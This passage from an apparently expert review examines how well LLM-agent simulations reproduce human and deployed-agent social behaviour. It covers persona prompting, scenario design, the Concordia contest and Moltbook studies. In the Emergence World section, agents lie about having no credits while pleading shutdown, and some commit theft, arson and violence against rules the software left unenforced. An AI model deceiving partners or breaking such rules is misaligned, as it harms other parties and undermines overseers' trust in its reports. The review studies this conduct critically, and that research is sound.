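Their first simulation copied an experiment on punishment by onlookers. One player refused to share any of a $10 endowment, and an onlooker could pay $2 to reduce that player's winnings by $6. A new player then decided how much money to entrust to the onlooker. The experimenter tripled this amount, and the onlooker chose how much to return. In the human study, people entrusted more to onlookers who had punished, and those onlookers did return more.

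Without personas, every agent punished, so punishers could not be compared with non-punishers. With personas, some agents did not punish, but agents trusted the two groups almost equally. The human pattern of trusting punishers more appeared only when another prompt asked agents to consider what kind of person they were dealing with. Agents then entrusted 50.0% of their money to punishers and 41.0% to non-punishers, compared with 61.9% and 45.5% among people.

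Cross and colleagues counted an effect as reproduced if it had the same direction as in people and was statistically significant. A simulation can reach significance more easily when its agents are too alike. The amounts entrusted to punishers had a standard deviation of 12.8 percentage points among agents and 37.4 among people. The simulated effect was about half as large as the human one in percentage points, but larger in standard deviations (0.63 against 0.44).

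The second simulation was a public-goods game in which players could gossip about each other and vote to exclude someone. The agents from the first simulation reproduced three of six human effects. Asking them to consider their best long-term strategy raised this to five, while asking about their emotions did not help. Since the researchers added components until the behaviour matched, some of this agreement comes from fitting the agents to the human data. More encouragingly, the agents given the strategic question still reproduced the main results of the first experiment.

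Cross and colleagues then used the agents to make two predictions. In the first, 64.8% of onlookers punished when others would learn of their choice and 48.9% when it stayed private. The researchers attribute the difference to concern for reputation and the punishment in private to moral motives. But GPT-4o agents without personas had punished every time, so the private rate may partly reflect the model's default behaviour.

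The second prediction was that discussion before each round would raise contributions. In the simulation, they rose from 35.8 to 38.2 points per group, out of a possible 40. Decades of research on communication had already suggested this. The study did not test either prediction on people. A prediction would be most persuasive if the researchers published it before collecting human data and earlier experiments had given reason to expect a different result.

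### The case for simulated participants

Anthis and colleagues argue that these problems are tractable and that the potential benefits justify working on them. Human participants are expensive, and representative samples are hard to recruit. Some experiments, such as a trial of a large policy change, may be impossible to run on people.

Some researchers point to three results as the best evidence so far that language models can simulate people. They report that in one study of 70 experiments on representative American samples, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in average treatment effects, after adjustment for measurement error. Another team trained a model on data from 160 human experiments, and it outperformed existing models of human cognition. A third team interviewed 1,052 people and built an agent from each transcript. The agents matched the participants' survey answers 85% as accurately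 as the participants matched their own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

This is much stronger evidence than a plausibility rating, but it mostly concerns people responding on their own. Bin Tareaf notes that the interview-based agents did worse in interactive economic games. An agent can predict a person's opinions well but still fail to predict how that person would react to nine rounds of free riding by other players.

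Anthis and colleagues identify five obstacles: too little diversity, bias in the portrayal of particular groups, a tendency to please the user, human-like results produced by mechanisms unlike those in people, and poor generalisation to new situations. *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026) still describes them as recurring problems. Some may be side effects of making models into good assistants, since people are not always agreeable or helpful. As one remedy, Anthis and colleagues suggest asking the model for an expert prediction of what a person would do, instead of asking it to play that person.

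Better prompts can also help with interactive decisions. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (Kong, Jin and Zhang, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5, on three published experiments. In a simple consumer-demand task, the models matched people once the prompt explained the experimental design. In a purchasing game and a crowdfunding game, where players had to anticipate each other, the models also needed guidance on how to reason. Some mismatches therefore come from the instructions rather than from a fixed limit of the model. But explaining the design may make a published experiment easier to recognise, and writing suitable guidance for a game requires knowing how people reason in it.

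For now, Anthis and colleagues recommend simulations only for pilot studies and exploratory work, where missing an interesting possibility can be worse than following a false lead. Larooij and Törnberg are far more sceptical about the method, but they also consider early-stage theorising one of its most promising uses.

### Whether to limit claims to collective patterns

Wu and colleagues propose a rule for deciding which claims a simulation can support. If the agents match human data on average but vary too little, researchers should claim only broad patterns in the group's behaviour. They should not claim exact proportions or interpret an individual agent's path. If the average is wrong as well, even the broad patterns may be unreliable.

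The networked Prisoner's Dilemma is a good test of this rule. The rule would permit the claim that cooperation falls early and then stabilises, which is true of both the agents and the people. It would rule out using the lattice simulation to estimate how many people hardly ever cooperate. That estimate would have been badly wrong because the agents varied so little.

Checking the average and the spread is not enough. On the heterogeneous network, the agents had 88% of the human variance, which would probably have passed as adequate, but their decision rule after cooperation was still wrong by about 36 percentage points.

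This matters when someone uses the simulation to study an intervention. Suppose a researcher adds players who always cooperate to the lattice, hoping that cooperation will spread. Agents that have just defected respond to more cooperative neighbours in the opposite way to humans who have just defected, so the simulation could get even the direction of the effect wrong. Bin Tareaf found an error of this kind with punishment. Four models got the direction of its effect on a group's contributions wrong, even though that direction is a broad collective pattern.

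Some collective patterns also depend directly on variety among individuals. The sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd of 100 people, each of whom will join a riot once enough others have. If one person needs nobody else, the next needs one other, the next needs two and so on up to 99, the whole crowd eventually riots. If everyone instead needs the average number, 49.5, nobody starts. Wu and colleagues ask researchers to check variety more thoroughly when their question depends on it.

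How far researchers generalise from a simulation should therefore depend on both the level of the claim and the conditions in which they have compared the agents with people. A match between group averages can support claims about similar groups under similar rules. Before using the agents to predict the effect of a new rule, researchers should at least confirm that the agents respond as people did to a rule already tested in experiments, such as one allowing punishment or communication.

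## How complex the scenario has to be

A simulation whose agents respond to a rule just as people do can still give misleading results if its scenario leaves out something that matters in the real setting. GovSim, for example, has five agents fishing a lake, without the debts, gossip and coastguard of a real fishing village. Adding such details would make the scenario more realistic, but each addition makes it harder to tell what caused the result. Modellers debated this trade-off long before language models existed.

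### Simple, descriptive or in between

The best-known advice is KISS, "keep it simple, stupid", which means starting with the simplest possible model and adding to it only when it fails. If a model has three rules, a researcher can change one and see what happens. Evans, Grimm and colleagues (2013) trace a version of this argument in ecology to C. S. Holling, who distinguished strategic models, which are kept as simple as possible to reveal general explanations, from tactical models, which include more detail to predict how a specific system will behave. In these terms, a Prisoner's Dilemma is a strategic model, and a simulation of one company's purchasing agents is a tactical one.

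*From KISS to KIDS* (Edmonds and Moss, 2005) proposed the opposite approach, "Keep it Descriptive Stupid". The modeller starts with the model that relates most directly to the evidence, including anecdotes and expert opinion, and simplifies only when the model and the evidence justify it. The paper's example is a simulation of household water use and social influence. A modeller who starts with a simple model has already guessed which details don't matter, and may never test that guess.

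*Pattern-oriented modeling of agent-based complex systems* (Grimm, Revilla and colleagues, 2005) describes how to choose an intermediate level of detail. The modeller collects several patterns observed in the real system and looks for a model just detailed enough to reproduce them together. Many models can match a single pattern for the wrong reasons, but each further pattern rules some of them out. In the networked Prisoner's Dilemma of the previous section, the agents reproduced the early fall in cooperation but not the spread between individuals or people's responses to their neighbours. Under this approach the model fails, and the patterns it missed show the researcher which parts to change.

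In *The inevitable “layering” of models to extend the reach of our understanding*, Edmonds (2023) questions the assumption that there will be a "sweet spot" where a model is both manageable and good enough to be informative. For some phenomena, any adequate model may be too complex for its builders to understand completely.

Language models weaken the usual case for simple scenarios. When two LLM agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff table has only four cells, but nobody can read the agents' decision rule as they could read tit-for-tat. A simple scenario therefore doesn't make the whole simulation simple. It still gives the researcher more control, because fewer things in the setting could have caused a change in the results.

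### Whether the agents are too detailed to explain anything

Zeng, Brown and Rounsevell (2025), in *Too Human to Model*, argue that LLM agents bring too much detail with them even when the scenario is simple. They develop the argument through a thought experiment based on the Bass model, which dates from 1969 and describes how new products spread. In its agent-based version, someone adopts the product in a given year if

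x₁ < p or x₂ < q × (share of neighbours who have adopted)

Here x₁ and x₂ are random numbers between 0 and 1, p is the influence of advertising and q is the influence of neighbours. If p = 0.01, q = 0.15 and four of a person's ten neighbours have adopted, the person's chance of adopting that year is 1 − 0.99 × 0.94, or 6.9%. Doubling q raises the chance to 12.9%, and the researcher can rerun the model to see how this changes the product's spread.

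Zeng and colleagues then imagine replacing the rule with LLM agents, such as an enthusiast called Novy and a traditionalist called Stony. Each step of the model represents a year, but a conversation lasts minutes, so one chat has to stand for a year of changing opinions. The agents might talk about the weather, so the researcher has to impose a topic and a time limit. Listing criteria for adoption in the prompt would make the conversation unnecessary, but without them the agents need a memory of earlier years, which the researcher also has to design. Stony has to resist a single enthusiastic anecdote but still be able to change over decades. The simulation produces a curve and a huge amount of dialogue, but it has no p or q to adjust. The agents are too elaborate to explain the curve, and the researcher has directed them too tightly for them to pass for real people.

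The researchers did not build this simulation. A researcher could partly solve the problem of the missing parameters by showing an agent the same situation many times with zero to ten adopting neighbours, recording how often it adopts, and fitting p and q to the answers to get a simple model of the agent. If the fitted model reproduces the simulated curve, the conversations were not needed to explain it. If it doesn't, something in the conversations or the memory probably mattered, and the researcher can remove parts to find out what. The mismatch in time is harder to fix, and it affects any simulation in which a short exchange represents months of social life.

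Zeng and colleagues rate LLM agents as weak for explaining mechanisms but strong for training, role play and helping a group reach a shared understanding. Their objections concern simulations of people. When the target is a set of AI agents that negotiate in writing for a few minutes, the simulation runs on the same time scale as the target, and the wordy dialogue is part of what the researcher wants to study.

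### The case against more Prisoner's Dilemmas

Critics of AI-agent studies more often object that the scenarios are too simple. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, an essay from a funder of research on cooperation between AI systems, argues that more Prisoner's Dilemma experiments are unlikely to help. Results from such simple games are hard to generalise, but complex scenarios make it difficult to distinguish willingness to cooperate from general reasoning ability. The essay also lists problems covered earlier in this report, including agents' sensitivity to wording, familiarity with the games and awareness of being tested.

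The essay's most distinctive argument is that an agent may appear cooperative because it is incompetent. An agent that doesn't notice it could gain by defecting behaves just like one that notices and refuses. The first agent's cooperation would be falsely reassuring, since a more capable successor might see the opportunity and take it. The essay's evidence that language models are poor strategists comes from 2024, so it may not apply to newer models. Researchers can test for the problem by telling the agent to maximise its own score by any means the game allows. If it still doesn't defect when defecting would raise its score, its cooperation under the ordinary prompt is not evidence of restraint.

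The essay proposes breaking cooperation into properties of individual agents, such as whether an agent keeps commitments when doing so leaves it worse off, correctly judges whom to trust, or punishes others for breaking a norm. One line of research would establish how each property affects what happens in groups. Another would measure how strongly a given agent has each property, using many tasks so that the result does not depend on one story or set of payoffs.

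Isolating a property is difficult. The essay's example of a property that changes group outcomes is universalisation in GovSim, but the prompt that tested it also included the sustainable catch, so it did not isolate the moral reasoning. An agent's properties can also depend on the other agents. An agent that keeps its promises to honest partners may stop once one partner lies, and testing the agent alone would not reveal this.

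The Cooperative AI Foundation acknowledges that a property may appear in one group and not in another, and it still sees a use for scenario simulations in testing predictions. Suppose separate tests show that one model is much more likely than another to keep promises it would gain by breaking. A researcher could predict that messages will help groups of the first model more, then run the game to find out. Even a Prisoner's Dilemma is informative when used this way, because the result can contradict the prediction.

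The Cooperative AI Foundation's call for research proposals, *Sandboxes and Testbeds*, asks for much richer environments, in which many agents interact for long periods with realistic tools, memory, economic constraints and communication channels. It also asks for a principled account of the deployment conditions under which people should and should not trust the conclusions. Adding realistic detail does not provide that account, because someone still has to find out which details the conclusions depend on.

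### What the scenario needs to contain

A scenario should therefore be judged by whether it contains the features that could change the result in the target, rather than by how detailed it is. Letting agents see who overfished could easily affect whether they overfish, but the species of fish in the lake is unlikely to. For claims about AI agents, the features most worth checking are the stakes, hidden information, tools, the mix of models, the length of the interaction and the enforcement of rules.

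Some important features of a simulation are in the program that runs it and never appear in its story. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* separates the agents' decisions from the scheduler that determines who acts when, the visibility mechanism that determines who sees what, and the transition rule that determines how actions change the world. It argues that the design of these three parts can dominate the outcome, although researchers often treat it as a technical detail.

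Scheduling alone can create inequality. Suppose five agents each ask for 30 tons from a lake that holds 100. Under GovSim's random allocation, each agent gets about 20 tons. If the program served the agents in a fixed order instead, the first three would get 30 tons each, the fourth 10 and the fifth nothing. All five made the same request, so a researcher who searched their conversations for the cause of the inequality would not find it there. If later agents could see how little was left, they might change their requests, and the order would then affect behaviour as well as income.

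The starting information matters too. When a simulation introduces a new regulation by adding it to every agent's prompt, all the agents receive it at once, whereas some people in a real population hear of a regulation late or never. The simulation would then overestimate the regulation's early effect, even if each agent responded exactly as an informed person would.

One objection is that writing out all these rules would bring back the rigidity of older agent models and leave the language model only to describe a result that the rules had already determined. *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* accepts the tension but replies that an unstated rule is still an assumption, now placed in a prompt or a default setting where it is harder to inspect. Researchers can check whether a rule determines the result by changing only the rule in one test and only the agents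 in another.

### Adding one feature at a time to a public-goods game

An invented example shows how to find the features that matter. Four companies share a database of reports on fraudulent suppliers, and each company has an AI agent that can spend time checking and adding reports. Every report benefits all four companies, but only the agent that adds it spends time on it. The operator of the database wants to know whether the agents would contribute more if they could exchange messages.

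A researcher starts with a basic public-goods game. Four copies of one model each receive 20 points a round for ten rounds, and the program doubles whatever they contribute and divides it equally among them. Each copy can see what the others contributed. The researcher then adds six features, one after another, and runs each version with and without messages. All the numbers in the table are invented.

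| Version (each keeps the features above it) | Contributions without messages | Contributions with messages | Effect of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic game | 45% | 75% | +30 points |
| Hidden information: agents see only the total | 40% | 55% | +15 |
| Stakes: neglecting its own work costs an agent part of its budget | 30% | 46% | +16 |
| Tools: agents must search records and file reports | 22% | 37% | +15 |
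| Mixed models: each company uses a different one | 20% | 24% | +4 |
| Long horizon: 200 rounds instead of ten | 12% | 13% | +1 |
| Enforcement: agents that do not contribute lose access | 70% | 72% | +2 |

Which features a scenario needs depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Hiding individual contributions halves the effect of messages, perhaps because nobody can check who kept a promise. Stakes and tools reduce contributions by similar amounts with and without messages, so they hardly change that effect. A researcher interested only in messages could leave out stakes and tools, but one who wanted to forecast the number of reports would have to include them.

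Adding tools also makes low contributions harder to interpret, because an agent may be willing to file a report but unable to. Researchers can check by keeping the tools the same and rewarding every agent for the group's total, as Yadav and colleagues did to remove the conflict of interest from their information-sharing task. If contributions stay low, the agents probably lack the skill.

With enforcement, contributions rise to 70% and messages add almost nothing, so in this example the operator should block agents that do not contribute. The basic game would have suggested a different priority.

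Enforcement was added last, when messages had already lost nearly all their effect, so we can't tell from the table whether it would also have removed the 30-point effect in the basic game. Testing every combination of the six features would take 2⁶ = 64 versions. A smaller check is to remove each feature from the full version in turn. One of these removals is already in the table, so this takes only five more versions, for a total of twelve. A feature that makes little difference both when added to a simple game and when removed from the full one is a good candidate for leaving out, though the check can still miss effects that appear only in other combinations.

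Even twelve versions require many runs. If contributions vary between runs with a standard deviation of 25 points, 24 runs per condition give a margin of error of about 20 points either way on a change in the effect of messages, which is too wide to establish the fall from 30 to 15 points. Narrowing the margin to 10 points takes about 96 runs per condition, or 2,304 runs in all. Most teams will have to test only the two or three features that seem most likely to reverse the claim and state that the others are untested.

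### Why researchers have to sample scenarios

All twelve versions concern one database, so they provide only one example for a claim about shared resources in general. Messages may have a different effect when the resource is a shared calendar or a limited supply of computing time.

Yarkoni (2022) argued in *The generalizability crisis* that psychologists usually treat their participants as a sample from a larger population, but rarely treat stimuli, tasks or research sites that way, even when their conclusions are meant to cover other stimuli, tasks and sites. Ignoring this variation can greatly increase the rate of false positives. *The Generalizability Crisis Revisited* describes one of Yarkoni's examples, a replication that tested how well people recognised the perpetrator of a crime. The effect was statistically significant, but Yarkoni held that this was not enough to call it general,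 because the analysis did not treat the stimulus and the testing location as samples.

The same problem limits simulations. Suppose researchers measure the effect of messages in k scenarios, with n runs per condition in each. Let τ be the standard deviation of the true effect between scenarios and σ the standard deviation between runs of the same condition. The standard error of the average effect is

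√(τ²/k + 2σ²/(kn))

More runs shrink only the second term. If effects vary between scenarios with a standard deviation of 20 points (τ = 20), the standard error with three scenarios is at least 20/√3 = 11.5 points, however many runs there are. With fourteen scenarios, it is at least 20/√14 = 5.3 points. The table compares two ways of dividing 420 runs among scenarios when σ is 25 points.

| Design | Runs per condition in each scenario | Standard error | 95% margin | Standard error with unlimited runs |
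|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 scenarios | 70 | 11.8 points | ±51 points | 11.5 points |
| 14 scenarios | 15 | 5.9 points | ±13 points | 5.3 points |

The margin for three scenarios is especially wide because three values give a very poor estimate of how much scenarios vary. With the same number of runs, the design with more scenarios can detect an average effect of 15 points, while the three-scenario design would probably miss an effect of 40.

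Real differences between scenarios can be larger than 20 points. GPT-4o's survival rates in GovSim's three stories have a standard deviation of about 42 points, although some of that spread is chance, because each story was run only five times. If we treat the three stories as a sample of all similar dilemmas, the overall survival rate of 53% has a standard error of about 24 points, so although it describes those three stories, it is nearly useless as an estimate for a fourth.

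The formula also assumes that researchers draw their scenarios at random from a defined set, but they rarely do. Most write a few stories that they expect to work. A better procedure is to list the situations the claim covers, such as the shared resources a company's agents actually use, and select from the list at random. A language model asked to write fifty scenarios may produce fifty versions of the same village, which would count as far fewer than fifty independent scenarios.

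Some claims need only one scenario. A single example can show that a kind of behaviour is possible, and an operator who cares about one database can study that database alone. Researchers need to sample scenarios when they draw conclusions about "social dilemmas" or "cooperation" without naming the setting.

### The Concordia contest

The 2024 Concordia contest aimed to measure cooperation across scenarios that the agents' designers had not seen. Smith and colleagues took its basic structure from Melting Pot, which separates the substrate (the rules of the world) from the background population (the other players in it). This separation lets the organisers test whether an agent copes with new rules, new partners or both.

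Each scenario also has a mode, either resident or visitor. In resident mode, most players are copies of the agent under test, and a minority are background players written by the organisers. This tests whether the copies still cooperate when a few outsiders are present. In visitor mode, background players are the majority, which tests whether the agent can adapt to the habits of a group it joins. An agent that always insists on meeting at the same pub might do well as a resident, because its copies agree, but badly as a visitor.

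The contest used five substrates: friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and a reality show made up of small games. The 25 teams that submitted final agents wrote code that could manage memory, do calculations and set the prompts for the language model. Every agent had to use the same model, Gemma 2, a small Google model with 9 billion parameters, so differences in score came from the teams' designs and not their budgets. The teams could practise on public scenarios for two months before the organisers tested their agents on 14 held-out ones.

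The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest score theoretically possible. Results varied greatly between scenarios, and in one the average came close to 0.9. Only five agents did clearly better than the contest's baseline, called the "rational agent". Most of the others did about as well or significantly worse.

Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the held-out ones. Smith and colleagues suggest that the teams may have overfitted their agents to details of the public scenarios. The held-out scenarios may also have been harder, because some included deliberately uncooperative partners, whereas partners in the public scenarios were cooperative. Comparing the baseline's scores on both sets would help separate these explanations. Nobody had tuned the baseline to the public scenarios, so a similar drop in its score would suggest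 that the held-out scenarios were harder.

The reported standard error of the average score is 0.005, which greatly understates the uncertainty about how these agents would score in other scenarios. If average scores differed between scenarios with a standard deviation of 0.2, fourteen scenarios would give a standard error of about 0.053. Even that may be too low, because the organisers created the held-out scenarios by changing the time, place and number of players in the same five substrates. If most of the variation is between substrates, the number of independent scenarios is closer to five than fourteen, and the standard error would be about 0.089.

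The small number of substrates also makes it hard to identify what the agents found difficult. Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the abilities they expected it to require. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower where the labels included persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. But in the published descriptions, only the pub substrate has the coordination label and only the reality show has the conventions label, so low scores under those labels could come from other unusual features of those substrates.

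An agent's ranking with one set of partners was also a poor guide to its results with another. In a final round, the best five submissions and the baseline played each other. The agent that had ranked first on the held-out scenarios came last under Elo, the rating system used in chess, and the agent that had ranked fourth won. Other ranking methods placed the former leader fourth, but every method ranked the same agent first.

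The scores are now mainly of historical interest because they come from one small model that sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. Researchers could still reuse the procedure by running the same agent designs and scenarios with a current model, although the published scenarios would no longer count as held out.

### Emergence World

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) puts far more into a single scenario. Ten agents lived for 15 days in a simulated town with more than 40 locations and real news and weather. They had over 120 tools and three kinds of memory, needed energy to survive, and could trade credits, write laws and vote to remove each other. The researchers created five such worlds, four with a different model each and one with all four models mixed.

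| World | Agents alive after 15 days | Actions that broke a rule against violence, theft or arson | Verified false claims of having no credits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0% | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 5.3% | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 4.6% | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 0.4% | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 of 10 | about 1.4% | 7 |

Claude agents never attacked, stole from or burned down anything, but they were caught lying about their credits more often than any other agents. A simpler setting that offered only a choice between "Cooperate" and "Defect" would have hidden this contrast. In a typical case, an agent told several others that it had nothing left and would shut down, while the program's records showed that it still had credits. These records were essential because a language model had flagged 28 cases of deception in the mixed world, and the researchers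 could confirm only 12.

The same richness makes the causes of an outcome hard to identify. GPT-5-mini's agents broke few rules but all died. They might have been unwilling to help each other or unable to manage their energy with so many tools available, and the totals fit either explanation. Repeating the simulation without the need for energy would show how the agents treat each other when survival is not at stake.

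The small number of runs is a greater limitation. Akkil and colleagues ran each world several times and report that the general outcome was consistent, but they publish figures from only one run of each and do not say how much the numbers varied. They therefore make no statistical claims about which model is better. Having ten agents and thousands of actions does not make up for the small number of runs, because only the runs are independent of one another.

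The study's most interesting suggestion is that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Grok agents broke rules in 4.6% of their actions when living only with each other, but in 0.4% when living with other models. Akkil and colleagues consider this consistent with Grok agents learning restraint from a law-abiding majority. However, the mixed world had only three Grok agents, which committed nine, one and zero violations. Its three Gemini agents committed 114, 102 and three, so even agents running the same model in the same world differed more than thirtyfold. With so much variation, we cannot tell from one run whether Grok's lower rate came from its neighbours, its assigned roles or chance. The evidence that Claude's behaviour got worse is weaker still, since the two Claude agents took more than 8,000 actions and committed only three violations, all by one agent.

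The violation rates measure obedience to written rules that the software did not enforce, which also limits what they mean for deployed agents. The prompts and tool descriptions prohibited theft and arson, but the tools for both still worked. By contrast, the program blocked agents from voting unless they were in the town hall. Akkil and colleagues recommend that deployed systems block forbidden actions in software. A system that did so reliably would have prevented all of these violations.

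Emergence World is best suited to finding effects that are worth testing in a smaller scenario. To test whether a law-abiding majority restrains Grok, a researcher needs two models, a few tools for stealing and trading, and a way to record violations. One condition could place three Grok agents among seven Claude agents, and the other could use ten Grok agents. Each run could be short, because the all-Grok population in the original study died out within four days. Leaving out the news feeds, laws and 15-day calendar would save enough money for many runs in several settings.

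## Checking simulations against deployed agents

Researchers who study AI agents rather than people can run the simulation on the same model that companies deploy. This removes one difference between the simulation and its target, but others remain. Deployed agents follow instructions from many different owners, who can step in at any time, and use tools that may fail. They also face real gains and losses, deal with partners that no researcher chose, and keep running for months while their platforms change.

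An agent's instructions can affect its behaviour more than its underlying model does. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks*, ran 13 agents for a week on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Five agents used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different personality files. The average length of their posts and comments ranged from 9 words, for an agent told to speak rarely, to 261 words, for one told to explain things. Four other agents shared the same files but ran on different models, and their averages ranged only from 96 to 216 words. A simulation that copied the model but not the owners' files would have missed the larger source of variation. The researchers wrote the personalities to be as different as possible, which partly explains the contrast. They also ran only one agent per condition, so we don't know how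 much two identical agents would have differed.

### What researchers measured on Moltbook

Moltbook opened in late January 2026 and works like the discussion site Reddit, except that only AI agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. Each agent runs on OpenClaw, a program on its owner's computer that wakes it every 30 minutes by default. The owner writes a file that describes the agent's personality. Each time the agent wakes, it downloads a checklist from Moltbook and works through it, reading the feed and perhaps commenting or posting.

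In aggregate, activity on Moltbook looks much like activity on a human site. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers 4.19 million posts and 19.6 million comments by 184,909 agents over eight months. A few posts attracted huge discussions, but most attracted little. The rate of new comments fell roughly in inverse proportion to a post's age, as it does on Twitter. Voting resembled human behaviour less closely. On Reddit, a post with ten times as many comments has about ten times as many upvotes, but on Moltbook it had only about six times as many.

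These regularities are weak evidence that the agents were interacting socially. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) points out that many networks have short paths and a few very popular members, including networks where nobody converses. Thousands of agents could produce the same pattern by reacting separately to whatever is at the top of the feed.

Replies are a better test. Holtz examined the first 3.5 days, with 6,159 active agents and 115,031 comments, and found that 93.5% of comments received no reply. Of the links between agents, 19.7% were reciprocal, compared with 30% to 70% on some human networks.

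*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covered 40 days, with 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments. In 85.6% of the threads with comments, no comment received a reply, and in 91.4% the post's author never joined the discussion. The first figure overstates how shallow the conversations were, because a thread with one comment cannot have replies to comments, and the researchers' software missed some nested replies. De Marzo and colleagues found that only 13.2% of discussions with at least 25 comments were completely flat. These longer discussions still had a median depth of only three levels, and they became wider rather than deeper as they grew.

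The most direct evidence on influence comes from Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*. They converted each post into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that they could measure how similar two posts were, and then ran two tests:

- **Votes.** They divided each agent's posts into consecutive blocks, for example of ten. They checked whether each block moved closer to the highest-scoring 30% of the previous block and away from the lowest-scoring 30%. For comparison, they repeated the calculation with the scores shuffled at random.
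- **Comments.** They checked whether an agent's own posts became more like another agent's post after it had commented on that post, using for example the 20 posts before and the 20 after. For comparison, they used random posts from the same day that the agent had not commented on.

In both tests the average change was close to zero, and the results largely overlapped with those of the comparison. Repeating the tests on wording instead of meaning gave the same result. The platform also had no lasting leaders, since the most influential agents changed from day to day.

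These tests could miss influence that affected only a few agents or only their replies within a thread. It is also unclear what the agents could remember. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe Moltbook agents as having no persistent memory between sessions, whereas Wilson and colleagues gave theirs a continuing session and a memory file. An agent that never sees its old scores cannot learn from them, so the result may reflect the software around the models more than the models themselves.

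*MoltGraph* (2026) comes closer to finding influence. In one community, when any of three particular agents commented on a post, other agents later commented on it 97% of the time. But the other agents might have commented anyway. To show that the first comment prompted the later ones, a researcher would need to compare these posts with similar posts on which the three agents had not commented.

### Whether Moltbook contradicts the simulations

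Simulations had led people to expect more mutual influence than this. In the naming game, populations of up to 200 agents settled on a shared name. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) reported that groups of agents reach consensus spontaneously up to a critical size, and that this size was larger than a typical informal human group for the most advanced models of the time.

The second result rests on a simple formula. An agent that sees everyone's opinion chooses opinion A with probability

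P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where m is the share of agents holding A minus the share holding B, and β measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 60 of 100 agents hold A, so m = 0.2. If β = 2, each agent chooses A with a probability of 69%, and the majority grows. If β = 0.5, the probability is 55%, and the majority shrinks. Consensus requires β to be above 1, and β falls as the group gets larger.

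The comparison with Moltbook is only partly fair. Agents in the naming game earned points for matching their partners, but Moltbook agents gained nothing by writing like their neighbours. In the consensus simulations, each agent saw a list of the others' opinions, while Moltbook agents had only a feed of posts. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) traces the critical size to how well an agent can detect a weak majority in such a list. The simulated agents also chose between fixed options, whereas Li and colleagues measured changes in the free text that Moltbook agents wrote.

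Moltbook is evidence against the broad claim that agents will develop shared norms if enough of them interact for long enough. It does not refute the narrower claim that agents can form conventions when they are rewarded for agreeing and can see what others chose.

A fairer test would simulate Moltbook's conditions, with a feed, a checklist, a variety of owners' files and no reward for agreement. If the simulated agents also stayed much the same, the simulation would have passed its first check. The researcher could then add a reward for matching to see whether the lack of one explained why the agents had changed so little. Ye and colleagues' simulated social network looks more like Moltbook than the naming game does, but it could not serve as this test because its agents had fixed opinions.

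A fair simulation would also have to let agents move between groups. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (Goyal, Pal and colleagues, 2026) compared five Moltbook communities with Reddit communities on the same subjects, using 73,899 posts and comments from Moltbook and 189,838 from Reddit. The Moltbook communities seemed unusually alike, largely because about 34% of agents posted in more than one of the five, compared with 0.5% of Reddit users. Among agents that posted in only one community, Moltbook's communities were at least as distinct as Reddit's. A simulation that assigned each agent to one group would not have reproduced the apparent similarity.

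### Separating agents from their owners

The main difficulty with using Moltbook as evidence is that people could control the accounts. *When Agents Talk* (2026) explains that owners' files set an agent's beliefs, topics and posting rules, although some owners leave more freedom than others. A study of deployed agents should include this influence because it is part of how agents are deployed. But a post that a person dictates, or writes through the agent's account, reveals little about the agent.

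*The Moltbook Illusion*, by a different researcher (Li, 2026), tried to identify the second kind of influence from the timing of posts. An agent that wakes on a schedule should post at fairly regular intervals, whereas a person steps in at irregular times. Li measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their average. An agent that posts every four hours scores 0, while one with intervals of 1, 1 and 10 hours has the same average but scores above 1.

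The data covered 14 days and 55,932 agents, of which 9,838 had posted often enough to classify. Li counted the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided.

However, timing is a poor guide to who wrote a post. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes and has a 10% chance of posting each time would score about 0.95 with no human involved. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 busiest agents still active were irregular, yet their actions were often less than a minute apart, which is so fast that software must have been running them. That analysis included comments, which Li left out, but it shows that automated accounts can act in bursts.

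Li's main check was a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Accounts under human control should have returned first, and 87.7% of the accounts that posted in the first six hours had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. But Li also reports that the share of accounts with regular timing jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart. Li attributes this to scheduled agents resuming first because they needed no manual reconnection, which contradicts the explanation that human-controlled accounts returned first.

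The shutdown may have distorted the classification. If the calculation included the 44-hour gap, an agent that posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the 14 days would score about 1.02, just high enough to count as human-influenced.

Li also traced six widely reported phenomena, such as a lobster-themed religion and manifestos against humanity, to the first accounts that posted about them. None of these accounts was clearly autonomous, but only 15.3% of the classified accounts were, so six accounts picked at random would include no clearly autonomous one about 37% of the time. It is plausible that humans wrote these posts, but the timing evidence does little to establish it.

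Some manipulation was much easier to see. Four accounts wrote about 32% of all comments in the first part of Li's data and posted almost all of them on a single day. When they commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Any average over comments from that period partly reflects those four accounts' behaviour, so researchers should also report results with each agent counted once.

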